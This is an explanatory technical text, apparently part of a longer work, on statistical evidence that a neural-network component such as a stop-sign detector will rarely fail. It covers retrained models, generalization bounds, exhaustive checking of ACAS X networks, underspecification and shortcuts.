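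### What carries over to a retrained model?

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls images that the old network got right and the retrained one gets wrong "negative flips". Work reviewed in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) shows that there can be many of them even between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They can occur even when the average score rises, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that successful adaptation is not evidence that a model is still safe after an update.

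After a component is updated, evidence about the rest of the system may still hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that if the update keeps the component's agreed interface, engineers may need to reassess only that component. The braking calculations could then remain valid, but engineers would need a new estimate of the detector's failure probability.

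Engineers often do regression testing, which means rerunning old cases after a change to check that nothing has broken. A negative flip, a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, proves that the update broke something. If the old failures guided the retraining, a clean result shows only that those failures are gone. It still counts as independent evidence if the test cases stayed hidden from the developers, but it needs the correction for adaptive reuse.

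Comparing the old and new networks can make part of the old test evidence apply to the new one. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses the fact that two models with the same output on an input either both fail or both succeed. The new model's failure probability can therefore exceed the old one's by at most ρ, the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, and measuring ρ takes no labels. Suppose the old detector passed 3,000 approaches, which puts its failure probability below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the two detectors then agree on 30,000 new unlabelled approaches, ρ is below 0.01% with 95% confidence. The new detector's failure probability is then below 0.11% with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

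Retrained models rarely agree that well. Balachandran puts typical agreement at 80% to 99.9%, so the disagreement rate ρ is usually at least as large as a 0.1% target. In that case, the team has to label the inputs on which the models disagree. To show that the failure probability rose by less than a tolerance ε, it needs on the order of ρ²/ε² labels, instead of ρ/ε² for randomly chosen inputs. With ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0.0002, that is roughly 2,500 labels instead of 250,000, although the team still has to record about 250,000 approaches to find the disagreements.

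Such a certificate means that the update is at most slightly worse, and slight losses can accumulate. If each of ten updates may add 0.0002, a failure probability of 0.001 can rise to 0.003 without any update failing its test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this problem under the name "bio-creep". One of its policies compares every update with the original model, which caps the total loss at a single tolerance. Another compares each update with the latest approved version, which encourages improvement but lets the losses add up.

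## Can the training data alone guarantee a failure rate?

All the claims so far depend on labelled data that the developers kept out of training. A generalization bound is a theorem that seems to make such data unnecessary. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's expected error on new inputs is at most its training error plus a penalty. The developers can compute the penalty from known quantities, such as the number of training images and the size of the network.

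A guarantee from the training data alone would be convenient, because the team could train on every labelled image it has and still get one for each retrained version. Under the two conditions in Pai's proof, the limit on generalization error would also be a limit on the failure probability. The European aviation regulator asks developers for quantifiable generalization bounds, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

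### Counting the models that training could produce

Zero training errors alone are weak evidence that a network will rarely fail in the field, because training selects the network for its fit to that same data. Picking a detector from a hundred candidates raises the same problem, but training selects from a much larger set. The same union bound corrects for this selection.

Let |H| be the number of models that training could produce, a list that the team has to fix before it sees the data. The chance that any model on it with a true error above ε gets n independent images right is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound:

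$$\epsilon=\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list that makes no training errors has a true error of at most ε, regardless of how the training algorithm found it.

A network with one million 32-bit parameters can be set in 2^(32,000,000) ways, so ln|H| is 32,000,000 × 0.693, or about 22 million. If the network makes no errors on one million training images, the bound on its error probability is 22. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because no probability can exceed 1, so it rules nothing out. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁴ would take about 2 × 10¹¹ training images, whereas the zero-failure bound needs 30,000 failure-free tests on held-out data for the same claim.

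The bound depends on the length of the list, so a team can improve it by choosing from a shorter one. Suppose the network still makes no training errors after the team has compressed it into a file of 10,000 bytes. There are only 2^(80,000) such files, and the bound falls to 0.055. (The team must choose the compression method before it sees the data. Otherwise it could invent a code in which its own network has a name one bit long.)

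| Description of the model | Bound after 1 million images without error, 95% | Images needed for 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million 32-bit parameters | 22 | 220 billion |
| 100,000 bytes | 0.55 | 5.5 billion |
| 10,000 bytes | 0.055 | 550 million |
| 1,000 bytes | 0.0055 | 55 million |
| 17 bytes | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| Any model, tested on held-out images | 0.000003 | 30,000 |

The last row applies the same formula to a list of one model. At 95% confidence, its numerator is ln 20, or about 3. Each byte in a model's description adds 8 ln 2, or about 5.5, to the numerator, so each byte requires almost twice as many additional images as the whole held-out test.

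The formula also requires a network that makes no training errors at all. For other networks, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give the general version, in which R is the true error and R̂ the training error:

$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The square root makes the penalty 3.3 for the full network and 0.17 for the compressed one, and makes it shrink more slowly as data accumulate. Reducing the compressed network's penalty to 10⁻⁴ would take almost three trillion images.

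### VC dimension

Counting models fails if the parameters can be any real number, because there are infinitely many models. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by counting the different patterns of answers the models can give on a finite set of inputs. The VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no models is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. A straight line can separate three suitably placed points in a plane in all eight ways, but it cannot separate any four points in all sixteen ways, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 3. With n independent examples, the gap between training error and true error is roughly at most √(VC/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

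For neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of parameters. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that even a small network can make the bound vacuous. The version of MNIST they use, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 55,000 training images, each 28 pixels square. A first layer of only 72 units has 72 × 784 = 56,448 weights, more than the number of images.

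*Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the French aerospace, car and rail industries (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), applies the VC bound to a safety target. For a model with a VC dimension of 10⁵, keeping the gap between training error and true error within 10⁻⁵ requires about 10¹⁵ training samples. Delseny and colleagues call the approach theoretically correct but practically intractable.

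### PAC-Bayes bounds

Both bounds charge the team for everything the network could have learned. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") charges only for what it did learn. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the standard version for losses between 0 and 1 as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

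- **P**, the prior, is a probability distribution over models that the team fixes before it sees the training data.
- **Q**, the posterior, is the distribution over models that comes out of training. The left side is the average true error of models drawn from Q, and the first term on the right is their average training error.
- **KL(Q‖P)**, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. It measures how far training has moved from the prior.
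- **n** and **δ** are again the number of training examples and the permitted chance of a wrong bound.

The prior P does not have to represent anyone's beliefs, unlike priors elsewhere in reliability work, which represent beliefs about the failure probability. The theorem holds for any P fixed in advance, and a poor choice only makes the penalty larger.

Suppose P spreads its probability evenly over |H| models. If Q puts all its probability on one model, KL(Q‖P) is ln|H|, as in the finite-class bound. If a tenth of the models fit the data well and Q spreads its probability evenly over them, KL(Q‖P) is only ln 10, about 2.3. The penalty is therefore small when a large share of the models fit the data well and Q spreads evenly over them.

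Dziugaite and Roy's experiment used this idea to get the first useful bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Then they added as much random noise to each weight as the network could tolerate without making many more errors, searching for the noise levels that gave the lowest bound. For one network with 600 hidden units, the divergence was 5,144 and the noisy network's training error was 2.8%. The formula above gives a bound of about 24% at 95% confidence. Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version, which gave 16%.

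The bounds for all their networks were between 16% and 22%, while the error on held-out data was about 3%. The bounds apply only to the noisy network, which draws new weights for every image, not to the ordinary network that an engineer would install in a car.

### Where the tightest bounds come from

Compression gives a PAC-Bayes bound for a single network without noise. The prior assigns higher probability to models with shorter descriptions, so the divergence is roughly the length of the compressed file in bits times 0.693. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used this method to get the first such bound for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The bound on the error rate was 96.5%, which the paper describes as far from tight.

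Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further. They started from random weights θ₀ and a fixed random matrix A, and trained only a short list of numbers w, so that the weights are θ = θ₀ + Aw. They rounded the entries of w to a few levels and gave the most common levels the shortest codes. Their best network for MNIST fits into 0.38 kilobytes. For a network of this size and 60,000 training images, the standard formula gives a penalty of about 13 percentage points. A sharper version brought the whole bound to 11.6%.

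The next table shows much lower bounds. The confidence level is 95%, except for Bazinet and colleagues, who use 99%. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Bound on the error | Uses held-out labels? | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, training data only | no | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data | yes | 1.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% |
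| Bazinet and colleagues, best result | yes | 1.8% | 17.4% | – |
| Göring and colleagues, trained from scratch | yes | 2.6% | 12.4% | – |
| Göring and colleagues, features learned elsewhere | yes | – | 1.4% | 23.1% |

The large drop is between the first row and the others, which use part of the labelled data as a test set. In the second row, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on one part of the data, used it to define the prior, and computed the bound on the rest. The best bounds came from networks that learned almost nothing from the rest. The divergence was then nearly zero, which reduced the bound to a variant of Hoeffding's inequality applied to held-out images. Lotfi and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and argue that only bounds with a prior independent of the data explain why networks generalize.

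Bazinet and colleagues bound a network's error by adding the error of a simpler stand-in to the share of inputs on which the two disagree, as Balachandran did for a retrained detector and its predecessor. They trained their best stand-in on a random part of the labelled data and bounded its error by testing it on the rest. Stand-ins with other kinds of bounds gave looser bounds on the network's error, at least 3.5% on MNIST and 28% on CIFAR-10. A bound based on the sizes of the network's weights needs no stand-in, but it was 314 million percent on MNIST.

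In October 2026, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published the lowest figure in the CIFAR-10 column for a network trained from scratch, in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They divide the training data into five parts and train a network on each combination of four. Its last hidden layer turns every image into a point in space. A simple classifier then labels each left-out image by a vote among the nearest training points. The bound on the final network, trained on all five parts, is the sum of three limits:

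1. the simple classifier's error on the left-out images,
2. how often it disagrees with the network trained on four parts,
3. how often that network disagrees with the final one, measured on unlabelled images.

For their best CIFAR-10 network, the three measured rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Statistical margins raise the total from 8.7% to 12.4%.

The unlabelled images are the standard CIFAR-10 test set. With their labels, the final network shows an error of 4.3% on those 10,000 images, and the exact binomial bound is about 4.7%. The elaborate bound does not need those 10,000 labels, but it is almost three times as high. The figures of 1.4% and 23.1% are bounds from an ordinary test on about 10,000 held-out images. The test was of a simple classifier built on a network that somebody else had trained on other data.

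These methods also give loose bounds when errors are rare, which is when safety engineers need them most. If the simple classifier made no errors on 10,000 held-out images, the formula of Göring and colleagues would give a bound of 0.14%, compared with 0.03% from the zero-failure bound. Their bound is higher because the formula includes an extra ln(n + 1) term and a correction for trying seven versions of the vote. Göring and colleagues warn against relying on their guarantee alone to approve high-stakes systems, since it covers classification error and not the safety of a deployment.

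### Bounds for language models

The most impressive bounds from training data alone are now for language models. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on problems whose answers a program can check. The bound includes a penalty for the size of the final change to the model, but not for the original model, which existed before fine-tuning began, or for the search that led to the change. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a large change first, trained a much smaller one to match it, and rounded the smaller one's values to five levels.

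In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. This proves that the model learned something that carries over to new problems, but the guarantee is still far from a safety target. In three of the four domains, which had roughly 440,000 to 500,000 training problems each, the main penalty was 7 to 8 points. This penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so cutting it from 7 points to 0.01 would take 490,000 times as many problems, or more than 200 billion.

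The theorem requires that the original model not depend on the fine-tuning problems, and this premise may not hold. Some of the problems come from public collections such as MMLU, which dates from 2021, so a recent model may well have been trained on them.

Bounds on how well a model predicts the next word, or part of a word, are looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per prediction for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Random guessing would give 15.62 bits, and the model's measured result is 7.37. The bound guarantees that the model does at least as well as guessing evenly among 29,000 possibilities instead of 50,000. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the bound is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for guessing. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) explains that larger models can have smaller gaps because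 their losses vary less from word to word and because rounding their parameters reduces their accuracy less.

### Training data are rarely a fair sample

Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data. Every bound in this section has that condition, and it is harder to meet with training data than with a test set. Developers choose training images to teach the network, so they add extra snow scenes because snow is difficult, and mirrored or darkened copies of existing images. A bound computed from these images applies only where snow is as common as it is in the training set, and the copies are not independent examples.

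Correlation between frames weakens the guarantee here as much as it does in testing. Suppose the one million training images come from 25,000 recordings of 40 frames each, and only the recordings are independent. With the 10,000-byte network, the finite-class bound on the share of recordings that contain an error is 55,000/25,000, or 2.2, which is again vacuous.

### Networks that can memorize anything

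Zhang, Bengio and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They trained ordinary networks on standard image collections after replacing the labels with random ones. According to Dziugaite and Roy, the networks still reached almost zero training error, and training took only slightly longer.

If a coin flip decides each label, no network can be right more than half the time on new images, so a valid bound on the failure rate must be at least 50% for a network that has memorized random labels. A bound that depends only on the training error, the number of images and the family of possible networks must give the same value for the real stop-sign detector, because all three are the same for both networks. No proof can therefore get a useful bound from those three quantities alone.

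This objection does not apply to PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, because they also depend on the network that training produced. Dziugaite and Roy repeated their experiment with random labels, and the divergence rose from 5,144 to 201,131, which correctly made the bound vacuous. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, any network large enough to fit them took more space after compression than the training data did. Random labels lack the regularities that a short description can capture in real images.

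In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) also challenged these more refined bounds. Uniform convergence means that training error and true error are close for every model in a family at once. Theorists can try to shrink the family by including only the models that the training algorithm produces, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which the bounds fail even for this smallest family.

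In the simplest case, each input has one part that reveals the label and a very large number of coordinates that contain random noise. A linear classifier learns the useful part, but its weights also fit the noise in its training examples. On new inputs the noise is different and its effect mostly cancels out, so the classifier is almost always right. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set produces a set that is exactly as probable as the original, yet the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A guarantee that covers both sets therefore has to allow a gap of almost 100% between the error on the data and the true error, even though the classifier's true error is close to zero.

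This result rules out a method of proof but leaves other options. It concerns guarantees that limit the gap between measured and true error in both directions. On the reversed data, the measured error is far above the true error, while a safety claim only has to exclude a true error far above the measured one. The stand-in method of Bazinet and colleagues is another option, since the network itself need not belong to a family with a good bound. A held-out test avoids the problem completely because it evaluates one fixed model.

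The last reply is the one that matters to a safety team. Bounds from training data may be the right tool for explaining why networks generalize, which is a worthwhile scientific aim, but certifying one particular network is an easier problem. A team with a million independent labelled images can hold out 30,000 of them for testing and get a better guarantee than any known theorem provides from the other 970,000. Training-data bounds would be attractive only if the team had too little labelled data to spare a test set, but then n is small and the penalty is largest.

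### When the training data contain every possible input

Training data alone can guarantee a failure rate in one case, when they include every input the component can receive, together with the right answer. Engineers can then check the component on all of them. Christensen and colleagues study such a component, a neural network for ACAS X, a future system that tells pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft.

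The designers of ACAS X calculated the best advice for each combination of distance, angles, speeds and a few other quantities, and stored it in a table. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can learn to reproduce most of the table in far less space. Engineers then run the network on every entry and save each one it gets wrong in a second, small table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed there. Christensen and colleagues call the combination a Safety Net.

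They built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source versions of the system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each and reproduced at least 97% of the entries. The networks and the small tables together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for turns, and more than ten times less for climbs and descents.

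A network that errs on up to 3% of its inputs would be unusable for this purpose by itself, but with the small table, the combined system agrees with the original on every entry. In the weighted sum for the failure probability, 1_f(x) is then zero for every x. The sum is therefore zero whatever the probabilities of the inputs are, so the engineers need no confidence level or operational profile.

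But the guarantee covers only the points in the table, and a real aircraft is usually somewhere between two of them. If the system rounds its measurements to the nearest point, the network never receives an unchecked input, but the advice for that point may be wrong for the actual position. To address this, an earlier Safety Net study divided the space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network's advice across each whole box. It fixed the speeds of both aircraft and the time to closest approach to keep the task manageable. Agreement with the table also does not show that the table is right. If the designers' model of how aircraft move is mistaken, the network reproduces the mistake.

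Exhaustive checking therefore suits components with few inputs, a limited number of levels for each input, and a specification that gives the right answer for every combination. Controllers that compress an existing table are a good example. Seven inputs with 20 levels each make 1.28 billion combinations, which a computer can check in about 21 minutes at a million per second. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones, so size can be a problem even for these controllers.

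The stop-sign detector meets none of these conditions. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has about 10²³⁶ possible forms, and a road camera produces far larger pictures in colour. Even with unlimited computing time, the engineers could not check the detector's answers, because no table lists which of the possible pictures show a stop sign.

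## Why can models with the same data and the same test score behave differently?

The stop-sign detector will mostly meet pictures that are in no dataset, unlike the network for ACAS X. Training data give the right answer only for the pictures they contain, and any combination of answers on all the others is consistent with the data. The trained network still gives an answer for each one. Its architecture, the training procedure and the random seed settle which answer that is. (The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, which typically sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training images.)

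D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. In one of their examples, infections early in an epidemic grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so collecting more of them would not determine β and D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But the usual formula for the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), gives 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. The pair that the fitting program returns depends on where its search starts.

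Suppose stop-sign detector A recognizes the octagon and the lettering, while detector B also needs the sign to be red. On one approach in a million, the sun has bleached the sign almost white. A test set of 100,000 independent images then has a 90% chance of containing no bleached sign. If it contains none, the two detectors give the same answer on every image. Training on images without bleached signs doesn't favor A either. In a sunny town where 2% of the signs are bleached, A still works, but B fails on 2% of approaches, ten times the target of 0.002.

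### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues measured how far such models diverge. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also used BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. They fine-tuned it 30 times with different seeds and initialization schemes. They then ran all the networks on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. Some tests used artificially damaged ImageNet pictures. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

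| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets had nearly the same accuracy on held-out images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's held-out score did not usefully predict its score on the pixelated images. The effect was much weaker on ObjectNet. Pixelation lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 56 points on average, and most of that loss was common to all the networks, so no choice among these seeds would have avoided it. Underspecification explains why the networks differ from each other, but here that matters less than why they all do badly.

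The medical results are similar but rest on less data. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on 287 images from a new type of camera than on 3,712 standard test images, and the smaller sample does not easily explain this. For ten networks that classify skin conditions, the evidence of differences between skin types was only exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the held-out test. But when the sentences paired "a man" or "a woman" with an occupation, the correlation between a model's judgements and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

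The effect persists in newer networks. For *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with two billion parameters on 460 hours of audiobooks six times, with a different random seed each time. On held-out audiobook recordings, the share of wrong words differed by at most 0.04 percentage points between the six models. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the held-out audiobooks did worst. All six started from the same weights, so the order of the recordings probably caused most of the variation, although Ginjala and colleagues did not control every source of randomness.

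Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's influence on the gaps between groups of speakers, but some influence remained. The amount of data alone does not explain the improvement, because the variation across seeds grew by 37% when clean speech increased from 100 to 460 hours. Other tasks seem less sensitive to the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares language models trained with three seeds and finds mostly stable results on grammar tests, with more disagreement on a few tests where accuracy was fairly low.

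### Training different models on purpose

Changing the seed samples only the models that training happens to favour. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, searched for others deliberately. They trained several networks at once on the same data and penalized any two for reacting to the same features. Let g₁ and g₂ be the networks' input gradients for an image, which list how strongly each output reacts to a small change in each pixel. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

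$$\cos^2(g_1,g_2)=\frac{(g_1\cdot g_2)^2}{(g_1\cdot g_1)(g_2\cdot g_2)}.$$

For a picture with two pixels, a network that reacts only to the first has the gradient (1, 0), and one that reacts only to the second has the gradient (0, 1), so the penalty is 0. If the second network reacts equally to both pixels, its gradient is (1, 1) and the penalty is ½. Another penalty discourages reactions to changes that never occur in natural images. Without it, the networks could minimize the first penalty and still make the same predictions on every real photograph.

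Data determine less about how a network reaches its answers when more networks can fit the same data in different ways. In one test, networks answered questions about pictures, such as whether the man next to a hammer wears glasses. Three of them gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture.

### Shortcuts

Detector B's need for red is a shortcut, meaning reliance on a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but not everywhere the component has to work. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts, which may label any animal on grass as a cow. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that average accuracy can stay high while accuracy for some groups is unacceptably low.

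D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shortcuts that improve held-out accuracy from those a model can use or ignore with little effect on it. In one study they cite, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the image, so a model that ignores them loses some held-out accuracy. Identically trained models should all learn a shortcut like this. When a shortcut has little effect on held-out accuracy, the models will rely on it to different degrees, as the 100 language models did with gender.

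No general rule separates good features from shortcuts. Teney and colleagues point out that a bird classifier should rely on shape and ignore the background, while colour can be a sensible cue for traffic signs. Even routine training settings can affect which features a model relies on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger steps during training make networks less dependent on misleading features.

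### What can a description of the training data support?

The size, coverage and balance of a dataset are the same for every model trained on it. The six speech models would therefore score the same on any such measure, although their error rates on Common Voice differed by up to 8.57 points. A carmaker might cite these properties as evidence that its detector is reliable, for example by saying that its ten million training images cover all the weather in the operational design domain and show as many night scenes as day scenes. To infer a failure rate from them, the carmaker also needs a premise about how training uses the data, and it has to test the finished model to check that premise.

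In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) groups criteria for training data with other design measures, such as the choice of architecture, that can make weaknesses less likely. Engineers then validate their effect by measuring the model's failure rate and other properties, such as how its errors are distributed. A record of coverage is still useful for finding gaps. For example, if no training image shows snow, the team knows to test in snow first.

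A team could instead make a claim about the training procedure by running it many times and testing every resulting model, but a strong claim takes a lot of training. If ten retrained detectors all pass a stress test, the team can conclude from the zero-failure bound, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 26% of seeds would produce a detector that fails it.

An ordinary test result is still valid. The zero-failure bound does not depend on how a network works, so 100,000 independent tests without a failure put the failure probability below 0.003% for both detector A and detector B. Both claims are true under the distribution the test images came from, where B fails once in a million approaches.

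But the bound limits an average. If one kind of input makes up a share w of the distribution and the overall failure probability is at most p_U, the failure probability for that kind can be as high as p_U/w. For p_U = 0.003%, this gives:

| Share of all approaches | Expected number in 100,000 tests | Highest failure probability for this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
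| 0.1% | 100 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 30% |
| 0.0001% (bleached signs) | 0.1 | 100% |

### Does a better test score predict better results elsewhere?

In many experiments, models with equal test scores do not differ greatly on other data, although they could. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They tested each model on held-out data and on shifted data, which come from a different distribution. They compared the results on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve (84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2).

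On this scale, results for most pairs of datasets fell close to a straight line. Held-out accuracy explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy among CIFAR-10 models on a rebuilt test set, and 98.4% among satellite-image classifiers on images from later years. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved its results along the line. This is the best argument against worries about underspecification, because it suggests that whatever improves the ordinary test score also improves accuracy on other data.

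Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. The clearest was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. Models with a held-out accuracy of 95% scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

Models with higher test accuracy sometimes do worse in the field. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, compared versions of the same Camelyon17 network after different amounts of training. Versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. They found inverse relations, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets. The pattern disappeared when they kept only networks with equal training time, which may be why earlier studies had missed it.

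A benchmark may also fail to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift in the data does reveal this, and show that under those conditions models' accuracies on the original and shifted data no longer fall on a straight line. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show the line, so those benchmarks probably do not test for shortcuts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to break the relation.

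Held-out accuracy can also correlate strongly with accuracy on new data overall, yet correlate negatively on most of that data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any medical finding. On 71,433 images from a new source, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86. They then used optimization to select 55,000 of these images on which the correlation was −0.60. On this subset, more than three quarters of the new data, models with better held-out accuracy tended to do worse.

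Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on others, which makes it less likely that the search for an unfavourable subset produced the reversal by itself. Random subsets kept the positive relation. The size of the subset varied a lot. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the relation reversed on only 250 of 3,929 images. It did not reverse for vision-language models that had received no training for these particular tasks. Those models may still rely on shortcuts, since both sets of images may have been equally like, or equally unlike, their training data.

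### Does the relation hold for rare failures?

Miller and colleagues found the straight line by comparing models of very different accuracy. The 50 ResNets that D'Amour and colleagues trained had almost the same held-out accuracy, so a line would predict almost the same result for each, and the differences between them are scatter around it. The two findings are therefore compatible. A safety team that has already rejected the weak candidates is choosing among models of similar accuracy, for which the line is least helpful.

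The line also describes common errors. A test set of 10,000 images, like the one for CIFAR-10, cannot show an error rate below about 0.03%, so experiments of this size say nothing direct about much rarer failures. Suppose the line continued anyway, and a shift lowered every model's accuracy by 0.5 on the probit scale (an invented figure):

| Error rate on held-out data | Error rate on shifted data | Increase |
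|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 0.0001% | 0.0011% | 11 times |

Even with a perfect line, therefore, a shift that roughly doubles common errors could make one-in-a-million errors eleven times as frequent. No line based on held-out accuracy can distinguish detectors A and B, because they have the same test score. Held-out accuracy is a reasonable guide for discarding poor models, but it is weak evidence that a good model will rarely fail on different roads.

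### Narrowing the choice between models

Stress tests can reveal differences between models that score the same on an ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. A team can compare results for different groups within its test set, such as day and night images. It can collect new data that differ in a known way, for example with another camera. Or it can change one thing in an image, such as the colour of the sign, and check whether the output changes when it should not.

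If the team thinks to test bleached signs, detector B will fail on the first one. If detector A passes on 299 independent approaches to bleached signs, its failure probability on them is below 1% with 95% confidence. In the sunny town, where bleached signs make up 2% of approaches, they would then add at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the overall failure probability, a tenth of the target. The hard part is thinking of bleached signs before they cause an accident. In D'Amour and colleagues' language experiments, models that did well on one stress test often did no better than other models on another, so passing a stress test gives little evidence about weaknesses it wasn't designed to detect.

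Inspecting what a model relies on might reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) predicts whether a language model's answers are correct from the internal features that cause those answers. A method that simulates changes to these features gave the best predictions on 8 of 10 tasks with shifted inputs, while the model's own confidence became much less informative. However, many features that predicted correctness on familiar inputs did not predict it on shifted ones. Inspection also requires a person to recognize a shortcut, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that some shortcuts are invisible to people. For example, neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and nobody knows how. Burton regards inspection as support for other evidence, because what it measures may not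 lead directly to failures.

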